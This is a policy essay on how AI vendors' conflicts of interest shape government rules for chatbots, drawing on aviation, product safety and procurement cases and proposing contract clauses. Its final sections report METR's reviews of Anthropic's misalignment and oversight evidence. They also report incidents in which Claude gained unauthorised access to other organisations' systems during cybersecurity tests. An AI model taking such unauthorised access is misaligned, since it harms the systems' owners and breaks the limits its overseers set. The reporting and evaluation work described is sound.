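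The same test suits AI partnerships. If xAI and El Salvador publish their frameworks, a reader could check each duty against what Grok did before the deal. The parallel is imperfect because English ministers wanted people to drink less, which set them against the brewers, whereas a ministry that has adopted a chatbot wants teachers to use it, as does the vendor. Because the partners disagree less, a weak rule may attract even less attention.

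### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft

In aviation, the problem was in how compliance was checked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer's employees to certify, on the agency's behalf, that an aircraft meets FAA rules. This saves public money and uses the knowledge of people who understand the design. It is delegated checking rather than co-writing, because Boeing's employees did not jointly draft the rules. The closest parallel in AI is Utah's agreement with Doctronic, whose own physicians review the AI's decisions.

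A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Investigators blamed new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

A US House committee investigated the 737 Max crashes for 18 months. It held five hearings, reviewed about 600,000 pages of documents and interviewed senior people at Boeing and the FAA, according to Fortune (2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote the conclusions, so the report is not a neutral technical inquiry, but it draws on an unusually large body of evidence. Boeing said it had cooperated fully and "learned many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

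The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). One example was a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, although federal guidance assumed that pilots would need four. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA also failed to pass on important information.

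Boeing had commercial reasons to play down the software. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, Boeing was rushing the design to win orders and decided against requiring extra simulator training, which made the plane cheaper for airlines to operate. An employee who told the regulator about the slow response would have put that selling point at risk.

Better information would not have solved everything. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House report quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In those cases, people at the agency understood the danger but lacked the authority to act on it.

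The FAA and Boeing both concluded that the certification had followed the rules. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said the problem was that "it was compliant and people died". Utah's agreement with Doctronic carries a similar risk, because following the company's own workflow is enough to meet several legal duties.

### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The law still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but the FAA must now approve each employee who does it.

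The FAA separately took away Boeing's right to issue the final approval for each finished plane, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. This approval only establishes that a particular plane is fit to fly, whereas the certification of MCAS concerned the design of every 737 MAX. An independent inspector who checks the finished plane can still miss a fault that began earlier in the factory. In January 2024, more than four years after government inspectors took over the final approvals, a panel flew off a nearly new 737 MAX in mid-air.

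The FAA then tried a more informative approach, in which Boeing's staff and government inspectors alternated weeks doing the final checks from September 2025. The two groups were reaching similar findings, so in July 2026 the agency let Boeing resume doing all the checks (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Government inspectors will spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

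Having Boeing's staff and the inspectors alternate weeks is a fairly good test, because planes from one week should be much like those from the next. If Boeing's staff had been lenient, they would probably have reported fewer problems than the inspectors did. But they knew about the comparison and had good reason to be careful while it lasted. Similar findings could also mean that both groups missed the same faults.

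There is less evidence on whether design approval has improved. In October 2026 the FAA cleared the 737 Max 10, the largest version, after long delays, extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights (OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026)). The slow approval suggests that the FAA has become more demanding, but it will take years of service to know whether the plane is safer.

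### Baby walkers and a test that outsiders can repeat

Letting industry help draft the rules has worked better for some technical standards. Many children used to fall down stairs in baby walkers, wheeled frames that let infants move around before they can walk. Manufacturers, consumer advocates and government staff worked on a voluntary American standard through ASTM, a private standards body. A 1997 revision required walkers either to be too wide for an ordinary doorway or to have brakes that stopped them at the edge of a step.

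Baby walker injuries fell from 20,100 in 1995 to 8,800 in 1999, a drop of 56%. *The Reasons and Associated Injuries Related to Baby Walkers Use Among Children* links the decline to voluntary and mandatory standards, but the mandatory federal rule on stair falls came only in 2010, so it can't explain the earlier decline. Parents may also have bought fewer walkers as doctors warned against them, and the two totals alone don't show how much of the drop came from that and how much from better brakes.

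Several features of the case probably helped. A child's fall down the stairs is obvious, and a federal system already collected injury figures from hospitals, so no manufacturer controlled the evidence. A laboratory could test a walker simply by rolling it towards a step and seeing whether it stopped, no matter who had written the standard. Manufacturers also had a reason to accept a costly redesign, since governments could ban the product.

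Canada banned baby walkers in 2004 and resisted a legal challenge from the industry. *Baby walker injury, disability, and death in a high-income middle eastern country* describes three gaps in the American standard: not every manufacturer belonged to the trade association that certified walkers, a fast-moving child could overcome the brakes, and brakes do nothing to keep a child away from a hot stove. American emergency departments treated more than 230,000 infants for walker injuries between 1990 and 2014, according to *Parental Beliefs and Attitudes Toward the Use of Baby Walkers*, and paediatricians still want a ban in the United States.

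The standard seems to have made walkers much safer without settling whether anyone should sell them. Manufacturers could explain how a brake might work but were badly placed to decide whether infants needed walkers at all. Similarly, an AI company can explain how to filter a chatbot's answers but has an obvious stake in whether seven-year-olds should use one.

### Conditions for a good result, and products that keep changing

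The cases differ in too many ways to prove which feature mattered, but a few conditions plausibly explain why the walkers turned out differently from the Responsibility Deal and the 737 MAX.

| Condition | In other industries | For AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see failures. | Hospitals counted walker injuries. The danger of MCAS became public only after people had died. | This holds for abusive replies. A pupil who learns less, or a summary that omits a key fact, is much harder to notice. |
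| Outsiders can repeat the test. | Any laboratory could test a walker. Boeing held the simulator results. | A ministry can test a chatbot itself, but needs many trials because answers vary. |
| The rule requires something new. | Walker makers had to redesign. Evaluators doubted that the Responsibility Deal changed much. | Officials can compare a draft with the vendor's existing practice. |
| The government can say no, and its experts have authority. | Canada banned walkers. FAA managers overruled their specialists. | This carries over in law, but it weakens once schools or clinics depend on one product. |
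| The product stays as tested. | A walker does not change after sale. Boeing needed approval for a new version of its plane. | Vendors can update a model at any time, so this carries over badly. |

The last condition causes the most trouble, and even aviation, which has long experience of changing products, handled it poorly. The 737 MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, and the FAA approved it by amending an existing certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Amending a certificate saves a regulator from re-examining parts that have flown safely for decades, but it also encourages everyone to treat the new version as a familiar plane.

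Boeing had to bring the new version to the FAA, but an AI vendor can retrain a model, change its hidden instructions or loosen a filter overnight while teachers still see the same name and logo. Earlier test results may then no longer apply to the current product. Doctronic's count of clean renewals, for instance, should arguably restart after a major update.

Starting again after every small change would be impractical and would delay repairs. A vendor that discovers its chatbot giving dangerous advice should fix it the same day. Officials could instead keep a set of test cases, such as 500 questions from pupils, and run it after each update. They should keep the questions hidden from the vendor, which could otherwise train the model to do well on them. The tests would catch a chatbot that had become worse at fractions, but they would miss a new kind of failure nobody had thought to include.

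The FAA's weekly turns could cover part of that gap. In a pilot like Utah's, state-appointed physicians could review the AI's decisions one week and the company's physicians the next. The state could then compare their judgments, and resume the comparison after every major update. On the gout panel and at Boeing, the people with a conflict of interest knew that someone would compare their judgments with those of independent colleagues, and the judgments were similar. If the company's reviewers are careful only because of the comparison, the state would have to continue it for as long as the model keeps changing.

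## Safeguards against conflicts of interest, and the evidence on whether they work

Governments dealt with biased suppliers long before they bought AI. Procurement law restricts companies that help define what the government will buy and then offer to sell it. Other safeguards, such as disclosure and limits on changing jobs, come from medicine, standard-setting and the civil service. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, though apparently never where a ministry was writing rules with an AI vendor.

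### When the supplier writes the specification

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs purchasing by US federal agencies. Subpart 9.5 covers organizational conflicts of interest, in which a contractor's other work or interests could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. A line-by-line comparison in Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025) shows that the government barely changed this subpart when it rewrote the regulation in 2025.

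If a contractor writes complete specifications for an existing product and an agency uses them in a competitive purchase, the contractor may not supply that product for a "reasonable period", which lasts at least until the first production contract ends. The rule on work statements, which describe the job an agency wants done, is stricter, since even helping to prepare one generally bars a contractor from supplying the system or service.

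In one of the regulation's examples, an agency pays Company A to write performance criteria for computer equipment and then holds a competition based on them. Company A should be excluded from the first purchase. The same reasoning would apply if a benefits office paid a chatbot company to write its requirements, and the company specified that the assistant must read 2,000 pages at once, which no rival's model could do. The ban depends on the company's role in writing the requirements, so officials don't have to prove that it meant to shut out its rivals.

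In another example, if a company designs a training curriculum for an agency's staff and the agency adopts it in its request for proposals, the company may not deliver the course. OpenAI agreed to a similar combination of roles in Greece, where it helps design teacher training for its own product, but Greece did not hold a competition that would have raised the question.

The exceptions are wide. A company may still sell its product after giving the government data on it at the government's request. Companies that act as industry representatives may help to refine a specification and then sell the item, provided officials supervise and control the work. The ban on work statements also doesn't apply if the supplier is the only source, took part in developing the system, or was one of several contractors that prepared the statement. When several contractors prepare it, rivals can stop each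 other from adding features that favour their own products, but they sometimes want the same thing. Three chatbot companies, for example, might all prefer a work statement that sets no minimum for accuracy. An agency head can also waive the rules.

US federal rules on contractors' organizational conflicts of interest have stayed largely the same since the 1960s, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*. Congress ordered an update in 2022, after an outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time (Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*). The law names three kinds of conflict: unequal access to information, impaired objectivity and "biased ground rules" (Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*). A vendor that drafts the rules for its own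 product comes closest to the third.

The update to the conflict rules has stalled. In January 2025 the government proposed moving them from the part on contractors' qualifications to the part on improper business practices (Federal Register (2025)). When it rewrote the improper business practices part in September 2025, it left the proposal for a separate rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. The official *FAR Overhaul* text therefore still has the conflict rules in subpart 9.5. The government released a formal version of the rewritten Part 9 for public comment on 18 September 2026, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), but almost every federal agency already follows the 2025 text.

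### How Europe and Britain treat early advisers

European law is more relaxed about companies that advise first and bid later. Article 41 of the EU's procurement directive, 2014/24, covers any bidder that advised the buyer or otherwise helped to prepare the purchase. Like the directive, Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, aims to remove the advantage such a bidder gained before resorting to exclusion.

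| | US, FAR subpart 9.5 | EU, Article 41 | UK, Procurement Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual response | Bar the company from supplying what it specified, with exceptions | Give other bidders the same information and enough time to use it | Take steps so that the company has no unfair advantage |
| When the company must stay out | By default, for a limited period | Only if nothing else would ensure equal treatment, and after it has had a chance to defend itself | If no steps can remove the advantage, or the company refuses to take them |
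| What officials must write down | An analysis of any significant conflict, before they invite bids | The measures they took | A conflicts assessment, which they keep under review |

The European approach keeps knowledgeable companies in the competition, which matters in a market with few suppliers. But sharing information doesn't remove bias from the specification itself. If a ministry requires a feature that only one chatbot has, other vendors gain little from reading the notes of the meeting where that chatbot's vendor suggested it.

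All three systems mainly protect the other bidders and public money. None of these provisions would prevent a rule that treats every vendor equally but could harm pupils, such as one that lets a chatbot mark essays without a teacher's review.

### Free products, memoranda and prototypes

EU and British procurement law covers contracts "for pecuniary interest", which broadly means that the buyer gives something of value in return. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice considered a bid of zero euros in a Slovenian case, *Tax-Fin-Lex*. The bidder argued that the work would bring it references and access to a new market. The court held that these benefits were too uncertain to make the deal a contract for pecuniary interest.

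This reasoning fits free chatbots poorly. A vendor that gives its product free to a million pupils may gain future customers, evidence for its next sale and a say in the rules. These benefits are uncertain, but companies evidently value them. Charging a token price may not help much either, because most of the British Act applies only above certain contract values. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1.

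An unpaid memorandum usually falls outside these laws for the same reason. If the ministry later buys the product, however, Article 41 can apply to advice the vendor gave under the memorandum, because it covers involvement in preparing the purchase even without a formal consultation. Officials would then have to undo an advantage that had grown for two years while teachers built their lessons around the product.

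US "other transaction" agreements are a third gap. They involve payment, sometimes large sums, but the FAR does not govern them, so subpart 9.5 does not apply automatically. The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies were of this type. The Pentagon could have negotiated its own conflict-of-interest terms, and the redacted text may contain them.

The largest gap in these safeguards is timing. Procurement conflict rules apply to the text that decides who wins the contract, but officials usually write usage rules after the award, when no losing bidder has a reason to complain. A ministry therefore has to find other safeguards outside procurement law.

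### Disclosure can make advice worse

The simplest safeguard is to make advisers declare their interests, so that others can allow for the bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars after seeing each jar briefly from a distance. Advisers, who were also students, could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers earned more if their estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator's answer was high.

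| How the experiment paid the adviser | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high estimates, without telling the estimator | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high estimates, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led the advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4.00. The estimators became more suspicious, and their answers fell $6.02 below the suggestions on average, compared with $3.35 when they did not know about the conflict. But this additional $2.67 was not enough to offset the $4.00 increase. The advisers earned more with disclosure, and the estimators, whom it was supposed to protect, earned less.

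The same three researchers found the pattern again in later experiments, published as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice, and may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

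Other experiments found that disclosure was harmless or helpful. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) states its finding in its title. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reported that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict often avoided it if they would have to disclose it. That benefit doesn't extend to an AI vendor, which cannot avoid having an interest in its own product.

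Unlike a student guessing at coins, a ministry has weeks to decide, can ask a rival vendor for a second opinion, and may deal with the vendor for years, which gives the vendor a reputation to protect. The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how much a vendor would exaggerate, but they are better evidence that declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove the bias, and that an official who hears the declaration may wrongly assume it does.

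Officials already know that OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so they learn nothing from a declaration of that interest. They would benefit far more from knowing which sentences OpenAI wrote, because they could then read those sentences more carefully.

Disclosure also fails if those who must disclose decide that the requirement doesn't apply to them. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm complains that US civilian agencies do this when they use AI. They must label a use "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. In 2026 they listed more than 50 uses of AI in procurement and administration and labeled only one of them high-impact. An inspector general found that leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs had wrongly compared chatbots to a search engine. Timm represents contractors, who have an interest in knowing when software judges their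 bids, but anyone can check the count against the published lists.

### Keeping the vendor out of the drafting

A stronger safeguard removes people with a conflict from the decision. The best-known version is in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body that now belongs to the National Academies. Its standards include the following:

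- Candidates for a guideline panel declare their interests before anyone appoints them.
- Members sell investments in companies the guideline could affect, and stop marketing or advisory work for them.
- Where possible nobody on the panel has a conflict. If the panel can't do without such people, they stay in the minority.
- The chair and co-chairs have no conflict.
- Funders have no role in developing the guideline.

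In a 2012 paper, Kung, Miller and Mackowiak examined 114 American medical guidelines and found that fewer than half gave any information on conflicts of interest. Where the information was available, 71% of the committee chairs had a conflict. Most of these guidelines predated the standards, so the figures don't show whether the standards worked.

Studies of medical guidelines offer only modest evidence that excluding people with conflicts of interest changes recommendations. The case for exclusion therefore depends a good deal on what a ministry loses by it. If the ministry can get the same knowledge without letting the vendor draft, it loses very little by keeping the vendor out, so exclusion may be justified even if the bias turns out to be small.

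A small ministry may lack the expertise to write a workable rule without the vendor's help. The Japanese gout panel suggests a way to get that help while limiting the vendor's influence, because its members with conflicts joined the discussion but had no vote. A ministry could likewise send written questions to the vendor's engineers, let them comment on the draft, and then finish the rule without them. Officials would still have to find new wording themselves for any clause the vendor points out is unworkable.

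A harder problem with exclusion is that a vendor can influence the text before the panel exists. If officials start from a template that vendors paid for, or have taken the vendor's training course, even a panel free of conflicts may reproduce the vendor's assumptions. The rule on funders partly addresses this, because it would let Microsoft pay for a toolkit like TeachAI's or advise on it, but not both.

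### Independent chairs who hold the pen

For rules that affect a whole industry, the EU tried letting many people contribute while a few independent people wrote the text. The AI Act provides for a code of practice to help companies that make general-purpose AI models comply with it. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The chairs produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code came out in July 2025.

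Model makers were invited to separate workshops with the chairs, while most participants were not. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, attacked this in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). They complained that civil society groups had far less chance to speak in the large online meetings, where they often had to vote for questions with a thumbs-up. They also objected that Wavestone, one of the consultancies supporting the process, was a business partner of Microsoft, a conflict similar to the kind that prompted the American law of 2022.

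The Commission had explained in advance that the workshops were needed because the model makers would have to follow the code, so the chairs had to hear from them in detail. It also said the AI Office would share minutes with all participants. This is a reasonable argument for meeting the companies, but it doesn't explain why the chairs could not have offered equally long workshops to people who study discrimination or represent authors, who also had detailed knowledge.

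The outcome doesn't show whether the access mattered. Critics believe companies weakened the code's human rights protections from one draft to the next. But Meta refused to sign the final code, arguing that it went well beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both would probably have signed all of a text that the companies had fully controlled. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did sign, which could mean that the code was sensible, that it required little of them, or that they wanted to stay on good terms with the regulator.

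Publishing the drafts is the safeguard most worth copying. Readers could see which duties had become optional, and campaigners could protest while the text could still be changed. Britain did not publish the drafts of its school standards.

Independent authors still depend on companies for much of what they know about the newest models. They also need companies to sign the code, because it is voluntary, and this gives a large company a partial veto even if it has no part in drafting it. A ministry whose rules bind schools or clinics directly is in a better position because it doesn't need the vendor's signature, though it may still need the vendor's engineers to build what the rules require.

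### A union at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party involved in negotiations to prevent capture, and a recent American deal included a union. In September 2026 Microsoft agreed with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) to adopt guardrails and privacy standards for its AI tools in schools, according to Education Week's *Microsoft Commits to AI Guardrails for Schools* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic said they were discussing similar agreements with the union. Google, the dominant supplier of education technology to American schools, had not said whether it would offer the same protections (Euronews, *Microsoft introduces AI guardrails for US schools amid growing backlash*, 2026).

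The deal differs from Ayres and Braithwaite's model because it has two parties. The union made its own agreement with Microsoft instead of joining a negotiation between a government and a vendor, perhaps because no government had invited it to. Such an agreement can cover schools in states with no rules of their own, and the union doesn't have to wait for a legislature. But no regulator enforces the agreement, so if Microsoft broke a promise, the union would need a right under the agreement to seek a remedy.

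The union also receives money from the companies it bargains with. In July 2025 the AFT announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre for teachers, with $23 million from three AI companies. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. These are the same three companies that had signed a pact or were discussing one. Google was not a founding funder.

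An innocent explanation for that pattern is that companies find it easier to start another conversation with a union they already work with. The AFT also has about 1.8 million dues-paying members who elect its leaders, so a leader who gave away classroom protections would have to answer to them. The grants pay for training, not for the union's bargaining.

Even so, the AFT has a conflict of interest, because publicly accusing Microsoft of breaking the agreement could put the academy's largest grant at risk. A third party is most useful when it is free to walk away, as six health organisations did when they refused to sign England's alcohol pledges. The union did get Microsoft to agree to guardrails, which is some evidence that the money didn't silence it, but its response to the first serious complaint will be a stronger test.

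The AFT represents teachers, whose interests only partly overlap with those of pupils. A union may bargain harder over who marks essays than over what a chatbot remembers about a 12-year-old. A ministry that wants a third party should therefore also invite a parents' or children's rights group, and check who funds it.

### When the adviser joins the vendor

An official who hopes to work for a vendor may go easy on it, and one who has just joined it brings contacts and confidential knowledge. A case in the summer of 2026 tested Britain's rules on this. Matt Clifford, an investor, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and spent six months as the prime minister's unpaid AI adviser. A year after leaving that post, he took a senior job at Anthropic, according to a Guardian story excerpted in AInauten's *Architect of British government’s AI strategy joins Anthropic*. He was still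 chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, including work on AI.

The government approved Clifford's job at Anthropic. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, science minister McDonald (2026) said that officials learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. Anthropic added that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decide on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

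The arrangement became public on 2 September, and four days later Clifford decided to resign as chair. He said he didn't want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the facts fitted both accounts.

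openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI* objected that Clifford would have access to confidential information about British companies that his employer, Anthropic, might want to buy. Staying out of votes doesn't prevent this conflict. If he learns as chair in March that a start-up is short of money, he will still know it when Anthropic discusses an offer in June.

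The government imposed stricter terms for Clifford's last two months as chair, until 6 November. It barred ARIA and Anthropic from agreeing any partnerships and required ARIA to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest across his department. Officials found tougher safeguards within weeks, which suggests that the first ones were too weak, but none of this is evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic.

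McDonald's letter covers the chair of ARIA, not Clifford's earlier work as an adviser. Once people leave office, Britain relies on its Business Appointment Rules, under which former ministers and officials ask for advice before taking certain jobs. Anthropic has hired others who went through this process. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) covered a paid advisory role for the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, and another of the committee's letters covered his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith. The committee could advise but not punish, and the government abolished it in October 2025.

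Other bodies now apply the rules. In February 2026 they allowed, with conditions, Michael Potter, a former government chief digital officer, to take a paid seat on the advisory board of UKAI, an AI trade body (Civil Service Commission's *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organsiation Limited* (2026)). The government's head of AI incubation left on 31 March 2026 and started at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, on 13 April. In his last weeks in government, he had to avoid commercial discussions that could involve his new employer (DSIT (2026)). Such conditions restrict what people do in a new job or in their last weeks in the old one, but they seldom delay the move for long.

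Research is mixed on whether job prospects bias officials. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents appeared to be of lower quality. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) mostly found the reverse among lawyers at the US financial regulator. Those who later joined firms that defend its targets had tended to pursue cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill.

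The difference may depend on what the next employer wants. A law firm pays for someone who can win hard cases, while a company seeking patents benefits directly from a generous examiner. An AI vendor that hires the official who wrote a ministry's guidance could want either expertise or gratitude. A waiting period weakens both motives, but it also makes public work less attractive to people whom AI companies can pay several times as much. For governments that need AI specialists, a short ban limited to the vendors an official has dealt with is therefore easier to defend than a long ban on the whole industry.

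### Clauses a ministry could adopt

A ministry could attach the clauses below to any agreement with an AI vendor, paid or unpaid. The evidence for them varies a great deal. No study identifies the right waiting period, for instance, so the 12 months in clause 7 are a compromise. If the vendor resists, the ministry should prioritize keeping clauses 2, 3 and 9, because they require the vendor to give up almost nothing except influence.

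| | Clause | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | These terms apply whether or not the ministry pays for the product, and whether or not the rest of the agreement is legally binding. | Strong on the gap: EU and British procurement law generally leaves out free products, and the US conflict rules don't automatically cover "other transactions". |
| 2 | Ministry staff write the usage rules. The vendor may answer questions and comment in writing, but may not draft the text or vote on it. | Moderate: medical authors with conflicts seem to favour products somewhat more often, but for guidelines alone the result could be chance. |
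| 3 | When it issues the rules, the ministry publishes all drafts, the vendor's comments and its reasons for accepting any of them. | Practical: published drafts let critics trace changes to the EU code. Nobody can do this for the British school standards. |
| 4 | If the ministry meets the vendor about a draft, it offers teachers' and parents' groups an equally long meeting and publishes minutes of both. | Weak: the complaints about the EU workshops show unequal access, but not that it changed the code. |
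| 5 | The ministry marks any wording that came from the vendor, and an official with no part in the deal reviews it. | Moderate: in several experiments, a general declaration of interest failed to protect people and sometimes made advice worse. |
| 6 | A body that takes no money from AI vendors sees the same test results as the ministry and can require the regulator to investigate. | Mostly theory, supported by England's alcohol pledges, where critics could leave but apparently not block anything. |
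| 7 | Officials stop working on the rules once they discuss a job with the vendor, and wait 12 months before joining it. Nobody works for both at once. | Mixed on bias: patent examiners favoured future employers, but financial regulators mostly didn't. The ARIA case supports the ban on holding both posts. |
| 8 | A vendor that drafted a requirement may not bid for a contract based on it, unless an authority outside the ministry publishes reasons for an exception. | Long legal practice in the United States, though without a good measure of its effect. |
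| 9 | The ministry can change the rules or stop using the product at any time without the vendor's consent. | Utah kept the power to end its pilot, and can use it because patients have other ways to renew a prescription. |

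## What changes as AI systems become more capable

A ministry that can change its rules at any time still has to know when they need changing. The vendor usually learns first what a new model can do, and this leads to an argument for giving vendors a larger part in the rules:

1. Good usage rules require knowledge of the system.
2. The vendor holds most of that knowledge.
3. The gap between what the vendor knows and what the government knows widens as systems improve.
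4. Vendors should therefore have a larger part in writing the rules.

A government can require a company to hand over information without letting it write the rules, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, though they contain a good deal of truth.

### Rules that need inside knowledge

Some rules depend heavily on technical facts. A state that wants doctors to check fewer of an AI's prescriptions over time, as Utah planned with Doctronic, needs to know how often the AI is wrong and whether the last update changed that.

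Many other rules require much less technical knowledge. Whether a pupil can appeal against a mark, or who compensates a tenant after a wrong decision, depends on the law and on what people think is fair. Teachers also know things about how a chatbot is used that its engineers don't, such as which homework tasks pupils now leave entirely to it.

A government can also choose rules that work even when it knows little about the AI system. If a named official must approve every letter that stops someone's benefits, the rule works the same way whichever model drafted the letter. But it slows down good systems as much as bad ones, even a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials do. Technical knowledge therefore matters most when a government is considering relaxing a check, and the government can reasonably ask whoever wants the change to supply the evidence.

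### What METR could see at Anthropic

Some of the best evidence on the vendor's advantage comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its reviews of Anthropic cover catastrophic risks, not classrooms or clinics, but they show how much a skilled outsider can learn and on what terms.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) broadly agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods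 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the protection shrinks with each better model.

METR based this October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

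METR saw far more information for its next two documents, published on 5 November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that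 the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, these confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what Anthropic had removed. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

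Anthropic's reason for withholding details is plausible. An account of how it sped up its research would help its rivals, and anyone who fears fast AI progress should not want that account to spread. The company also left METR's main conclusions intact, including the unwelcome ones. But it could give the same reason for withholding evidence that is merely embarrassing, and readers would have no way to tell the difference.

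The August report gives a small example of what outsiders miss. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have been greater than that. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) points to METR's own admission that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's record weakens this objection somewhat. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that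 the risk was very low.

SE Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority to be there, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

### Incidents that the vendor missed

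Vendors hold most of the records about their models, but they don't always know what is in them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

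The vendor learned something about its own product because an outsider asked for the files. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. As of September, Anthropic had not yet assessed those transcripts.

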